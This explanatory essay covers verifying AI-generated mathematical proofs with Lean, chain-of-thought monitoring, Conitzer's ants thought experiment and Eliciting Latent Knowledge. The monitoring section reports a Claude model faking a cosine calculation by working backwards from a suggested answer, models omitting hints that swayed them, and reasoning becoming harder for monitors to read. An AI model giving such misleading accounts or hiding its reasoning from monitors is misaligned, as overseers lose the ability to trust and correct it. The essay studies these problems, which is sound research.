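Mathematical proofs are also usually much easier to check than to find, and a proof assistant such as Lean can do the checking. The author writes the theorem and proof in Lean's programming language, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by stated rules. If earlier lines establish P and "if P then Q", the kernel accepts Q. It rejects R, however plausible, unless a rule derives it from earlier lines.

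Lean itself could contain a mistake, and it has had such a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages so they can compare the results. Two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read it all.

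A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof. Its members had checked four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had already examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
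3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. But like the Navier–Stokes proof, this one had to follow Lean's rules, however Claude found it. Its concepts may also be fairly familiar. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a report on a Financial Times article, the mathematician Ana Caraiani calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created.

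### The manuscripts OpenAI released

Many of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 have been checked much less. All 722 came from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI sorted them into 372 families of related results, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

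Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and that a representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification.

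At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without a Lean version.

Nobody had yet verified one of the results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The result made number theorist Dongryul Kim's work easier, but 72news.ru reports that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Mathematicians can trust a proof they don't understand if Lean has checked it. Otherwise, they have to follow the argument themselves, and the manuscripts don't always make that possible. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results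 left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible.

A manuscript that comes with Lean code isn't necessarily verified. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-generated code needs several tests before it counts as verification, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. Of 290 theorems with code, around 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main result, according to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything.

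A similar problem affects OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that its Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If they did, a mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the Lean proof works would be studying the wrong argument.

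Checking a proof also requires access to it. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the equations behind particle physics. The company gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, so mathematicians outside the committee could not follow or check the argument.

### Where checking runs out

Lean can show that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes "whole numbers" instead of "primes", the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Experts can catch this mistake because the statement is one line long and every word has an exact definition.

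Most of what people want from a superintelligence has no formal definition. Suppose a government asks one whether to replace six small hospitals with one large one. Officials could check travel times, building costs, and whether patients do better in large hospitals elsewhere. But they couldn't derive from axioms whether better surgery in the city is worth a longer ambulance ride for people in remote villages. The superintelligence could prove that its plan scores highest on some formal measure of welfare, but the officials would still have to decide whether that was the right measure.

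Long-term effects are hard to evaluate for a different reason. Everyone might agree on what a good outcome is, but if a plan takes forty years to work, nobody can observe the outcome in time to reject the plan. A simulation can help only if its assumptions are right, and perhaps only a machine that understood the subject much better than we do could judge them.

Officials could split a big question into smaller ones and check those separately. This helps with travel times and costs, but it helps less when the danger lies in how the parts combine, since six reasonable measures can together have a bad effect that none has alone.

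### Reading a model's chain of thought

When nobody can check a result, supervisors can look at the reasoning that led to it. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI model reads what a model writes as it works and looks for signs that it intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and final answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, recommends more work on the method but warns that it misses some misbehavior.

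*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works at all. The first is that a calculation with too many steps won't fit into a single pass through a language model's layers, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. The second is that models have trouble leaving information out of their chains of thought, even when instructed to.

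Both reasons could stop holding. Korbak lists four trends that could end this opportunity: the text could drift away from readable English, training could put direct pressure on it, training could affect it indirectly, or developers could build models that do their long reasoning in numbers instead of words.

OpenAI has tried to avoid the direct pressure by not grading the reasoning. Pachocki says that when the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from such pressure. He still calls monitoring critical, but says OpenAI's evaluations show that the company can rely on it less and less, for three reasons:

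- Models now do their reasoning in the middle of conversations with people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, so it is harder to keep the reasoning itself free from supervision.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Models are becoming much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The last of these affects what a reader can learn about a machine's procedures. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, the text it does write may be an explanation for the reader and not part of how it solved the problem. Claude's false account of how it adds two numbers was a small example.

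In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic asked a Claude model for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine. By tracing its internal activity, the researchers found that it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to the value it needed, 0.8. It then presented 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine, so someone who read only the text would have seen an ordinary calculation.

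In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often models fail to mention something that influenced them. They put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%.

But using a hint takes very little reasoning, so the models didn't need to write about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. In their experiments, models that had to write out their reasoning struggled to hide their purpose from a monitor. Monitoring may therefore work best for complicated plans, which are the most worrying. But a plan that today's models can't form without writing may be easy for a later model to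 form without it.

Those models are now old. The newest evidence, which covers OpenAI's recent Astra models, is Pachocki's September 2026 statement that monitoring is becoming less reliable. He gives no figures, but he has little reason to exaggerate, since he calls monitoring the company's primary bet for finding out how its models generalize. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose three types of test that would let developers track the decline. They also warn that changes in training methods, data or simply model size could weaken monitoring.

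Pachocki hopes to combine the text with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. These monitors could reveal reasoning that the model never writes down. They would be less useful for xeno-representations, because a monitor could detect one that nobody could interpret.

### Humans aligned with ants

Concepts that people lack would also make it hard to tell a machine what to do. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem through a thought experiment in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* A superintelligence would probably have options that no one has thought of, so no one can give an example. Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, as ants understand them. He describes the results in seven short memoirs by humans who serve the ants.

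In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They do these tasks well but never study anything else. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because nobody wanted them to learn about diseases.

Another group of humans has more freedom and gets its satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. These humans set up enormous anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies so that they can spear them. Some ants die, which the ants could never have foreseen because they can't form the concept of a farm. Discussions of AI often include stories about machines pursuing a badly chosen goal, but in most of those stories people could have foreseen the problem. Conitzer thinks we might not understand what had gone wrong even afterwards.

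It might be safer to let the humans give information but never act. They can then tell the ants where food and predators are. But they can't explain infection, so a fungus kills the ants even though the humans know what it is.

In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A council decides that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Its members disagree about how to work out what the ants would want, and the question may not have an answer. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from ordinary ants that we might learn nothing from its wishes about what ants want.

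Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is fully satisfactory, and that many current approaches to alignment would fall short if AI were to us as we are to ants, though they could still be valuable for less advanced systems. He doesn't consider the problem hopeless, but he thinks solving it would mean facing some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are facts about right and wrong that a superintelligence could discover on its own.

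The obvious reply is that we, unlike ants, can ask questions, learn from the answers and build tools that extend what we can understand. Conitzer considers a version of this reply in which language, culture and help from AI let human understanding keep growing. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, even if the machine was better at everything. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the maximum, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important is beyond our understanding. He cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century.

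The example also supports the other side, since physicists without that intuition have used quantum theory to design lasers and computer chips. People can also judge some things by their effects. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses, and doctors could see that vaccinated people rarely caught the disease. Ants can't test an antifungal drug this way. But Jenner's test worked because people already had the concept of smallpox and knew they didn't want it. If a machine's plan had effects that none of our concepts covered, we wouldn't know what to measure.

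Conitzer also considers a machine that is far better than us at every intellectual task but has no experiences. It might know everything about the nerve signals behind pain without knowing what pain is like, just as a color scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room doesn't know what seeing red is like. Consciousness could therefore matter for alignment even if it makes no difference to reasoning. A machine without experiences might draw the same conclusions as a person from the same premises, but misjudge how much something matters to the people it affects. It could still learn a great deal from what they say and do, but nobody knows how much it would miss.

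### Translating goals between world models

The ants' difficulty has a more exact version. A machine's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and the machine may later replace that model with a better one. The old goal may then have no clear meaning, a problem Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis in 2011. Conitzer mentions an example from other researchers, in which people care about what happens to ghosts and an AI system realizes that there are no ghosts.

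Sometimes a goal can survive the change. Suppose a heating system's first model has only two states, "warm" with a value of 1 and "cold" with a value of 0. Its new model measures the temperature in degrees. One way to carry the goal over is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t)

- s is a state in the new model, such as 19 degrees.
- t is a state in the old model, which is either "warm" or "cold".
- φ(t | s) is the probability with which the translation matches s to t.
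- U_old and U_new are the values that the system gives to states in the old model and the new one.
- Σ adds up the results for all the old states.

If the translation matches 19 degrees to "warm" with probability 0.8, the value of 19 degrees is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If it matches 15 degrees to "warm" with probability 0.1, the value of 15 degrees is 0.1.

The difficult part is finding φ. De Blanc suggested choosing a translation that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. In the old model, switching on the heater turns "cold" into "warm", so the temperatures that the heater produces should mostly translate as "warm". No human has to define "warm" in degrees, but the method can preserve only what the old model contained. If the new model also includes carbon monoxide levels, a room at 21 degrees that is full of the gas still translates as "warm" and gets a high value. The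 people who set the goal would object, but the machine could not have inferred this from the two-state model.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, asks how people could get answers in their own terms from a machine with a better model of the world than theirs. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. The AI can predict what will happen in the vault, including things the camera doesn't show. The owners want to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

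They train it on cases where they know the answer. The trouble is that two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the AI knows into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as the answer. Suppose a thief leaves a perfect glass copy in place of the diamond:

| What happened | Reporter that translates the AI's knowledge | Reporter that predicts human belief |
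|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there, and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone, and the camera shows an empty stand | No | No |
| The diamond is gone, and the camera shows a glass copy | No | Yes |

The owners can grade only the first two cases, where the reporters agree. They need the right answer most in the third, where they would mark the honest reporter wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favor the translator, such as rewarding simpler or faster reporters, and described a situation in which each might fail. These situations are worst cases, and training might produce the translator anyway.

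In the vault example, the AI's model contains something that corresponds to the diamond. But a model might contain nothing that matches "diamond" or "still there", only distinctions from which the answer follows after a long calculation. The translator would then be much more complicated, while predicting human belief might be no harder than before. Training would therefore be more likely to produce a reporter that predicts what humans would believe than one that translates what the AI knows.
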